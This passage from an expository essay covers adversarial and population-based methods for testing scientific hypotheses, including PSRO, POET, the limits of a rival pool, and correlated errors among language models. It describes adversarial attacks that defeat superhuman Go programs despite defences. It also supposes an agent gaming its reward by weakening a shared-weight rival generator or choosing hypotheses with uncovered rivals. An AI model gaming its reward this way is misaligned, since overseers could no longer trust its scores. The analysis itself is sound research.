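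But the tip is blunt. If all ten of the strongest rivals exist, the equilibrium must include every one of them, just as it must include A, B and C in the enzyme game. Each new experiment can add another rival, which makes the game more like Blotto than Go. Most of the columns probably have no plausible mechanism, and data will eliminate some of the rest, so the real shape could be much narrower.

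By a standard result on zero-sum games, with n experiments there is always an equilibrium in which at most n rivals have positive weight, however many the generator has proposed. A lab with 30 experiments therefore never needs more than 30 rivals in its mixture at once, but it may need to store many more because the weights change as data and new experiments arrive.

### POET and solutions from other problems

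Czarnecki and colleagues say that the case for varied opponents also applies to varied environments when there is no opponent. The best-known example is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019. It keeps a population of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker.

1. Each walker trains on its own course.
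2. From time to time, the system makes altered copies of the courses. It discards those that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and prefers the most novel of the rest.
3. The system also tries walkers on one another's courses. A visitor that does better than the resident takes its place.

Training from scratch failed to solve the hardest courses POET had produced. Training on a graded series of courses leading straight to the same target also fell short on the hardest ones. In one run, the walker on flat ground settled into shuffling along on one knee, and more training on flat ground alone did not change this. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. The copy later returned to the flat course, replaced the shuffling walker, and improved further.

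The comparison somewhat favours POET, because the hard courses were ones that POET had already invented and solved. The test therefore excluded courses that direct training could solve but POET could not. The walker example is still good evidence that a search can need detours that nobody would plan. For hypotheses, it supports keeping weak rivals as parents, as the maze results did, and trying a mechanism from one family in another.

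A 2020 successor, Enhanced POET, compares courses by how all the walkers rank on them instead of by their physical features. This lets designers add new kinds of course without first deciding how to measure them. Comparing rival hypotheses by their predictions instead of their wording is the same approach.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

The strongest evidence against relying on training opponents comes from Go. KataGo, an open-source program, learned mainly by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. Tony Wang and colleagues (2022, 2023) trained an opponent specifically to beat a frozen copy of it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this opponent won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

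KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The defended program did well against the original opponent, but after Wang and colleagues retrained that opponent, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions. They also tried their own defence, in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table gives the new attackers' win rates. Search is the number of steps the defender looked through before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64.

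| Defender | Search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, second attacker | 4,096 | 65% | Not given here |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Not given here |
| After nine rounds, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |

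A third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in patches. New attackers beat this version too, so the original type of network was not the cause of the vulnerability.

The nine-round defence is the closest to an archive of rivals. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and its training data still included games from all earlier rounds. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers it had trained to resist. But a new attacker with a twentieth of the defender's compute won four games in five against it, a weakness that testing against the archive alone would have missed.

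One reading is that adversarial training doesn't generalise, however many opponents it includes. Another is that these nine attackers varied little, since each began as a copy of the one before and all of them exploited the same broad weakness in slightly different ways. Tseng and colleagues name diversity in training and how well defences generalise as the two gaps to close. They did not test a league with separate kinds of exploiter and regular resets, so we can't tell from this experiment which reading is right.

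To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started two attackers from a different point, the same early version of Wang and colleagues' opponent. The attacker facing the December 2023 program found a new kind of weakness, but the one facing the nine-round defender found the familiar kind again.

The defence did make attacks take more compute when the defender searched more deeply. The fresh attacker needed 500 GPU-days to win more than 60% of games at a search of 256, and slightly more than four times as many to reach 1,024.

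An experimenter that solves the meta-game exactly avoids part of this trouble. Once C is in the pool, a program can calculate that experiment 3 separates it, whereas a neural network has to learn the right response from examples and may fail on a slight variation. But the calculation covers only rivals someone has proposed. The Go results suggest a simple audit: once the experimenter is trained, engineers could reset a generator, give it about 5% of the original compute, and let it attack the experimenter. They should not judge the attackers by their general quality, since Tseng and colleagues describe their own attackers as weak players.

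### What the table costs

A meta-game with t experiments and t rivals has t² entries. Adding one member to each side adds 2t + 1 entries: t for the new experiment against the old rivals, t for the new rival against the old experiments, and one for the two new members against each other. At 50 a side, the table has 2,500 entries, 99 of which were added in the last round.

In a game, each entry in the table is an average over many matches. A 50-by-50 table has 2,500 entries, so at 100 matches per entry it would require 250,000 matches. A rival hypothesis written as a program may need only milliseconds per prediction. If a language model has to supply each prediction at a cent per call, the whole table costs about $25.

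Finding the best responses usually takes more computing time than filling the table. In their PSRO survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe ways to reduce both. Some variants train several responses in parallel, or store all strategies in one shared network so that each new strategy starts with existing skills. Another leaves out table entries that don't affect the weights, such as the old entries when all weights are equal.

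*Joint experience best response*, a 2026 method by Bighashdel and colleagues, reduces the number of practice games. Standard PSRO trains each side's response separately, with its own practice games. The new method has both sides play one set of games with their current mixtures, then trains both responses on the recorded games. In Leduc poker, with 100 rounds and 10,000 games per response, this cuts the total from two million games to one million.

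The simplest version matched PSRO closely in Kuhn poker, which is a tiny game, but in Leduc poker its exploitability stopped falling too early. The recorded games contain only moves that the current mixtures make, so they give little information about a response that plays differently. Bighashdel and colleagues tried several fixes.

| Method in Leduc poker | Practice games | Result |
|---|---|---|
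| Standard PSRO | 2 million | Lowest exploitability |
| Shared record | 1 million | Stalls at a higher level |
| Shared record, with random moves 10% of the time | 1 million | Moderately better |
| Shared record, following the response in training half the time | 1 million | Close to standard |
| As above, with separate training every tenth round | About 1.1 million | Matches standard |

These are averages over only three runs. The theorem also guarantees nothing at the best setting, where players explore half the time (δ = 0.5). If payoffs span a range R, the theorem caps what a player could gain by switching strategies at 2Rδ plus the training error. At δ = 0.5 that cap is at least R, which is already the most any player could gain.

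The savings apply to simulated practice, which is rarely the bottleneck in a laboratory. Rival hypotheses already share real measurements, since one run tests every rival that makes a prediction about it. But a lab can run into a problem like the one in Leduc poker if it runs only the experiments its current mixture favours, because the data then provide little evidence about a rival that differs from the focal hypothesis on other experiments.

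### How many real experiments

Suppose K hypotheses remain, one of them is true, and each experiment has two possible outcomes and no noise. No experiment is guaranteed to remove more than half the list, so in the worst case the lab needs at least log₂ K experiments. If each experiment can only confirm or rule out one hypothesis, the lab may need K − 1.

For K = 16, the lab needs 4 experiments if each splits the remaining hypotheses evenly, and up to 15 if each tests a single hypothesis. Testing one at a time takes 8.4 experiments on average if all 16 are equally likely, because the lab may test the true hypothesis early. The enzyme game also tests one hypothesis at a time. It has four hypotheses, counting the focal one, and if the focal hypothesis is true, the lab has to run all three experiments to rule out A, B and C, although two evenly splitting experiments would have been enough.

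Eslami (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification*, studies the same question for causal models. A generator proposes models of what causes what, and an adversary picks the intervention that best exposes them. Nobody knows the true outcome in advance, so in practice the adversary picks the intervention q with the largest value of

max d_q(M, M′) − λc(q),

where the maximum is over pairs of surviving models, d_q is the distance between their predictions, c(q) is the cost of the intervention, and λ sets how much cost counts.

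In one example, two quantities, X and Y, have correlation ρ. A model in which X causes Y and a model in which Y causes X fit passive observations equally well. If someone sets X to a, the first model predicts that Y will average ρa, and the second predicts 0. A larger a widens this gap, but if the intervention costs λa², the gap minus the cost is greatest at a = ρ/(2λ), or at the safe limit if that is lower. With ρ = 0.6 and λ = 0.2, the best a is 1.5, and the predictions differ by 0.9. Individual readings have a standard deviation of up to 1, so it would take about 20 repeats to put the two predicted averages four standard errors apart.

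Eslami's main result on the number of experiments assumes that some intervention always splits the surviving models into two groups, each with at least a share ρ′ of them. The number of rounds is then at most

log K / −log(1 − ρ′), rounded up.

For 16 models, this gives 4 rounds if the split is even, 10 if the smaller group has a quarter of the models, and 21 if it has an eighth. The last is worse than testing one hypothesis at a time, which needs only 15 rounds.

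The proof has a gap, because the intervention with the largest disagreement may not split the models evenly. Suppose four experiments each halve the list of hypotheses, with predictions 20 apart, and fifteen others each single out one hypothesis, with predictions 50 apart. Following the rule means running the fifteen first, and possibly all of them, when the four would have been enough. Choosing by expected information gain avoids this problem, as the earlier comparison of lopsided and even experiments showed.

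Eslami also ran a small simulation without noise. Four variables form a chain, and each of the three links can point either way, which gives eight models. Choosing interventions by disagreement found the true model in 1.5 interventions on average and never needed more than two. Random choice needed 2.24 on average. Both averages are below log₂ 8 = 3 because these interventions have more than two outcomes. For example, setting the second variable can produce six different patterns of response in the other three.

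Eslami stops at eight models, but the rule can also be worked out for the next case, a chain of five variables with 16 models. There, the rule starts by setting the middle variable.

| What the experiments can do, with 16 hypotheses | Most needed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, even splits | 4 | 4 |
| Two outcomes, each singles out one hypothesis | 15 | 8.4 |
| Chain of five variables, up to nine outcomes | 3 | 2 |

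The kind of experiment therefore matters more than the number of hypotheses. If a laboratory run costs $500, going from 15 runs to 4 saves $5,500. If each prediction costs a cent, checking 1,000 more candidate experiments against all 16 hypotheses costs $160, so searching for an experiment that splits the list evenly pays for itself if it saves a single run.

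## Explanations that no member of the population contains

An agent's hypothesis can beat every rival in a population and still be false, because the true explanation may be one that nobody proposed. The argument for rewarding an agent against a population runs as follows:

1. The reward depends only on how well the agent's experiments separate the focal hypothesis from the rivals in the pool.
2. The pool contains a serious rival of every relevant kind.
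3. The rewarded agent cannot influence the pool.
4. A high reward therefore shows that the agent ran a test that would have exposed the focal hypothesis if it were false.

Engineers can make premise 1 true by writing the reward that way, but premises 2 and 3 are both doubtful. Premise 2, *coverage*, is needed because the conclusion is about every way the focal hypothesis could be false. Without it, a high reward shows only that the test would have exposed the focal hypothesis as false if one of the listed rivals were true. Premise 3, *independence*, rules out ways of raising the score without running a better experiment, such as proposing W or padding the pool.

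### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford used the history of science to attack coverage in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). In Magnus's reconstruction of the argument (*Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, 2009), past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their favourite successful theories, and present scientists are probably in the same position. We should therefore not believe our best theories insofar as they rest on *eliminative inference*, ruling out the known alternatives and accepting whatever is left.

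One of Stanford's cases is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of a parent's body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material, which is closer to what biologists now believe.

Duhem raised this worry before Stanford did. Stanford's encyclopedia entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, quotes him on experiments meant to decide whether light was a stream of projectiles or a wave in a medium. Refuting the projectile theory would prove the wave theory only if no third account were possible, and physicists adopted a third in the twentieth century.

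Magnus accepts the argument for particular cases but not for all of science. If one of five people in a secluded manor committed a murder, clearing four of them shows that the fifth is guilty. Scientists may have a similarly complete list of possible mechanisms for a well-studied enzyme, but not for a newly discovered phenomenon.

He also argues that an unconceived rival need not be as well supported as the accepted theory. In 1785, special relativity would have fitted every observation, because nothing physicists could measure moved fast enough to distinguish it from Newton's mechanics. They would still have been right to dismiss it as a fantasy. This reply may justify their belief in Newton's mechanics, but it doesn't rescue the argument for populations. Newton's mechanics was false at high speeds, and no pool of rivals from 1785 would have led anyone to the test that showed this.

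Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, asks when a failure to find a rival is evidence that there isn't one. Let a be the probability, before any search, that no serious rival exists, and d the chance that the search would have found one if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that no rival exists is

1 / [1 + (1 − d)(1/a − 1)].

If a is 0.2, the results are:

| Chance of finding an existing rival (d) | Probability that none exists |
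|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 96% |

Dellsén argues that d depends on how long a theory has been accepted and on how its scientific community works. The hidden-rival test suggested for response oracles gives an estimate of d for a rival generator, but the estimate will probably be too high because somebody has already thought of the hidden rivals.

### When the true model is outside the set

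Statisticians face the same problem when they combine several models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) distinguishes three cases. In the *M-closed* case, the true model is one of the candidates, though nobody knows which. In the *M-complete* case, it is not a candidate, but researchers can still specify it. In the *M-open* case, it is not a candidate and researchers cannot specify it. King considers scientific discovery to be generally M-open.

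The usual method, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model's prediction by the probability that the model is true. In the M-open case, it favours the least inaccurate model, as Bayes' rule did when neither enzyme model fitted the high-dose reading. Suppose the true rate at some dose is 90, one model predicts 88, another predicts 94, and the noise is 2. Both models are wrong, but each run favours the first by a factor of about 4.5 on average, so after ten runs the odds are typically about three million to one in its favour.

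*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies this point to a method in which a language model writes the candidate models. The true model may not be among them, so the weights can concentrate on one wrong model. The proposed fix is *stacking*, which chooses the weights that give the best predictions of each measurement from the others. In the example, with many runs, stacking would give about 79% of the weight to the first model and 21% to the second, for an average prediction of 89.3.

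Stacking improves the forecast, but it doesn't make either model a better explanation or supply the missing one. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the more basic objection that it seems inconsistent to give models a prior probability of being true while knowing that the true model isn't among them.

One response is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, the claim that everything on the list is false. Suppose the focal hypothesis, A, B, C and the catch-all each start at 20%, and three experiments then rule out A, B and C. What remains for the focal hypothesis depends on how probable the catch-all made those three results:

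| Probability of each result under the catch-all, compared with the focal hypothesis | Final probability of the focal hypothesis |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| Half | 89% |
| One tenth | 99.9% |

Nobody can calculate the values in the left-hand column, because "something else is going on" makes no predictions. In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, Stanford (2009) agrees with the philosopher Sherri Roush that our inability to consider all the serious alternatives is the main challenge to believing in successful theories.

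The catch-all can't count in the reward either, because it fails the commitment condition in the admission test. It is still useful for reporting results. A lab could set the catch-all's starting probability from the share of earlier projects whose first pool lacked the accepted explanation, then publish the whole range in the right-hand column instead of a single number.

### Checks that need no rival, and a peak that nobody measured

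King recommends testing whether a hypothesis is adequate without comparing it to others. In a *posterior predictive check*, a program simulates many sets of data from the fitted hypothesis and counts how often they are at least as unusual as the real data. A *discrepancy model* adds a flexible error term to the hypothesis, which is large where the hypothesis fails. Like the chi-squared test, these checks work only where someone has taken measurements.

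Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, shows how an agent can avoid the measurements it needs. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, had to find the equation for a simulated system with three inputs. The output fell smoothly as the second input rose, except for a narrow peak covering 7% of that input's range and reaching up to 31 noise units above the curve. The starting data missed the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the agent saw its best equations so far, ranked with a penalty for extra constants, and chose two new conditions to measure.

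| Choice of experiments | Trials that measured inside the peak | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the widest gap | 32 of 32 | Not applicable |
| Random | 82% expected | Not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

Without a measurement inside the peak, the penalty ruled out equations that contained a peak. The remaining curves agreed across the gap and differed mostly at the low end of the range. GPT-6.1-Sol usually measured close to the point of greatest disagreement, but its top three equations typically differed there by only 0.68 noise units, so judged by their predictions, they were one hypothesis.

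This peak has the same form as "the rate follows the curve except at concentration 37", the contrived rival that the complexity penalty was meant to exclude. Any rule strict enough to exclude such rivals will sometimes exclude the true explanation, so the designers need some experiments that don't depend on the pool.

The comparison is limited because the two agents differ in more than their use of disagreement, and because the gap-filling rule had the advantage of information about which input carried the peak. Much of Sonnet 5.5's success may also come from a preference for round numbers, since it measured inside 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the 9 that didn't.

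Once an agent found the peak, it could often revise its equation. In a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet 5.5 solved 11 of the 32 in which it measured inside the peak, including all ten in which it measured at three or more positions there. This suggests reserving part of the budget for untested conditions. A lab that chose six of its 24 measurements at random would have a 35% chance of hitting such a peak, or 58% if it chose twelve. These measurements need their own budget because an agent rewarded for separating hypotheses would never choose them.

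### Estimating what the generator has missed

Taking more samples from the generator is another way to look for missing rivals. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking, shows when this is worth doing. The system draws n hypotheses independently and sorts them into families. If f₁ families appear exactly once, the chance that the next draw opens a new family is about

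f₁ / n.

If 12 of 100 sampled hypotheses belong to families that appear only once in the sample, the chance that the next hypothesis comes from a new family is about 0.12. This is because any of the 100 could have been drawn last, and 12 of them would then have been new. With 100 draws, the margin of error is at least 0.06 either way. The estimate also requires independent draws, so it doesn't apply when the model's earlier answers are in its context.

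The estimate measures only the generator's own range. Here are four generators for the enzyme problem:

| 100 draws | Families seen once | Good–Turing estimate | Serious rivals missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 0 | 0 | B and C |
| A and B, 50 times each | 0 | 0 | C |
| A, B and C, 88 times in all, and 12 one-off ideas | 12 | 0.12 | None |
| 100 unrelated pieces of nonsense | 100 | 1 | A, B and C |

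The collapsed generator in the top row looks complete, while the only one that found every serious rival looks incomplete. A low estimate is a good reason to stop sampling from a generator, but it doesn't show that the pool is close to the truth.

A second generator gives a better check. Suppose one generator finds 20 families and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The first has found 80% of the second's families. If the two are independent, the first has also found about 80% of all the families within reach, so there are about 25 in total. Together they have found 23, so about two are missing. But generators with the same blind spots overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimate too low.

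The second generator should therefore draw on different data or write hypotheses in a different form, such as equations, logical rules or small neural networks. An idea that is improbable as a sentence may be short when written as an equation. The enzyme tests by Kabra and colleagues offer some support for this, since handwritten and generated hypotheses did well on different kinds of mechanism.

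### An agent and a rival generator built on the same model

Independence can fail even if the agent never directly alters the pool. If the agent and the generator share weights, training the agent can also weaken the generator, because the agent gets more reward when the generator is weak. Using separate copies of the same model avoids this, but the generator will probably still overlook whatever the agent overlooked when it chose its hypothesis.

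The agent can also influence the contest by choosing the focal hypothesis. If the generator never proposes product inhibition, the agent can earn full reward by choosing hypotheses whose only serious rival is product inhibition. It would learn to do this by trial and error during training, even if the generator came from another company.

Several groups have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared wrong answers on two multiple-choice leaderboards. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better.

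| Source | Models | Shared error | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models | Same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 33% by random choice |
| Kim and colleagues | 349 models | Same wrong answer 42% of the time when both are wrong | 13% by random choice |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three forecasters | Error correlation 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 between people |
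| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok judges | Error correlation 0.56 | 0.07 between frontier and small open models |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, all three frontier judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

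These figures need some discounting. Some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, so random choice is too low a baseline. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) finds that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in 24 models' errors comes from a preference for certain answer letters. This result depended heavily on one small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds confident errors that GPT-4.1 shares with Claude models, but one of its comparisons involved only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes science problems that a whole panel got wrong in the same way. In one, four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram, so they shared a convention more than a false belief.

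Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting wrong answers by comparing each pair of models with the other 36. The excess agreement on wrong answers averaged about 0.14 out of a maximum of 1. But this correction treats any error that all the models share as chance, and such errors are the most dangerous for a pool of rivals.

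They also tested how to pick models that fail differently. A measure based on file compression predicted which pairs of models shared fewer errors, but differences in the meaning of their responses did not. The measure is how much one model's text helps to compress another's, after allowing for the characters they use. Excess agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet tested whether choosing generators this way produces better pools.

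A pool may suffer less from shared errors than a vote does. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A pool keeps every serious proposal, so it will contain the right hypothesis if even one generator proposes it. The 98.4% is an optimistic estimate of how often that would happen, because the models could guess from a list of possible answers, which a generator doesn't have.

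None of these studies measured failures to think of a hypothesis, but their correlations can illustrate what a second generator might add. Suppose each generator misses a given rival hypothesis 40% of the time.

| Second generator | Error correlation | Both miss the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 16% |
| From a different capability tier | 0.07 | 18% |
| Same base model, different seed | 0.38 | 25% |
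| Frontier model from another company | 0.56 | 29% |
| Exact copy | 1 | 40% |

The small open models were much less accurate than the frontier models, so assuming equal miss rates overstates how well they would do. But even if the small model missed the rival 60% of the time, the two models would both miss it only 26% of the time. Adding a weaker generator that fails differently can therefore help more than adding a strong one that fails in the same way.

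### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Shared blind spots | Direct measurements of shared errors, but not on hypotheses | Errors common to all language models |
| Separate rewards | A generator that benefits from proposing weak rivals | Game theory and game-playing programs | Rivals the generator cannot produce |
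| Human-supplied rivals | Gaps common to language models | Mostly indirect | Rivals that people have not conceived |
| Outcomes on real data | Any false prediction in the tested conditions | Simulated discovery tasks | Conditions that nobody tests |

Separate rewards remove the generator's incentive to offer W, but they don't make it more capable. In Go, attackers with their own reward found weaknesses that adversarial training had not removed, but no comparable test exists for scientific hypotheses.

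**Human-supplied rivals** could plausibly add explanations that the population lacks. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports excess agreement of 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, compared with 0.040 between two human readers. People who differ more in their judgements may also differ more in the rivals they propose, though the paper did not study hypotheses. People can't guarantee coverage either, since Stanford's examples are all cases where people failed to imagine an alternative.

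Outcomes on real data are the only safeguard that doesn't require anyone to think of the right rival. Someone other than the agent would draw test conditions at random after the agent had committed to its predictions, and part of the agent's reward would depend on the accuracy of those predictions. That part has to stay small, because an agent rewarded only for accuracy would do best with safe, uninformative hypotheses. Random tests can also easily miss rare failures. If the focal hypothesis is wrong in 7% of conditions, 24 random runs have an 82% chance of including at least one of them. If it is wrong in 0.1% of conditions, the chance is 2.4%.
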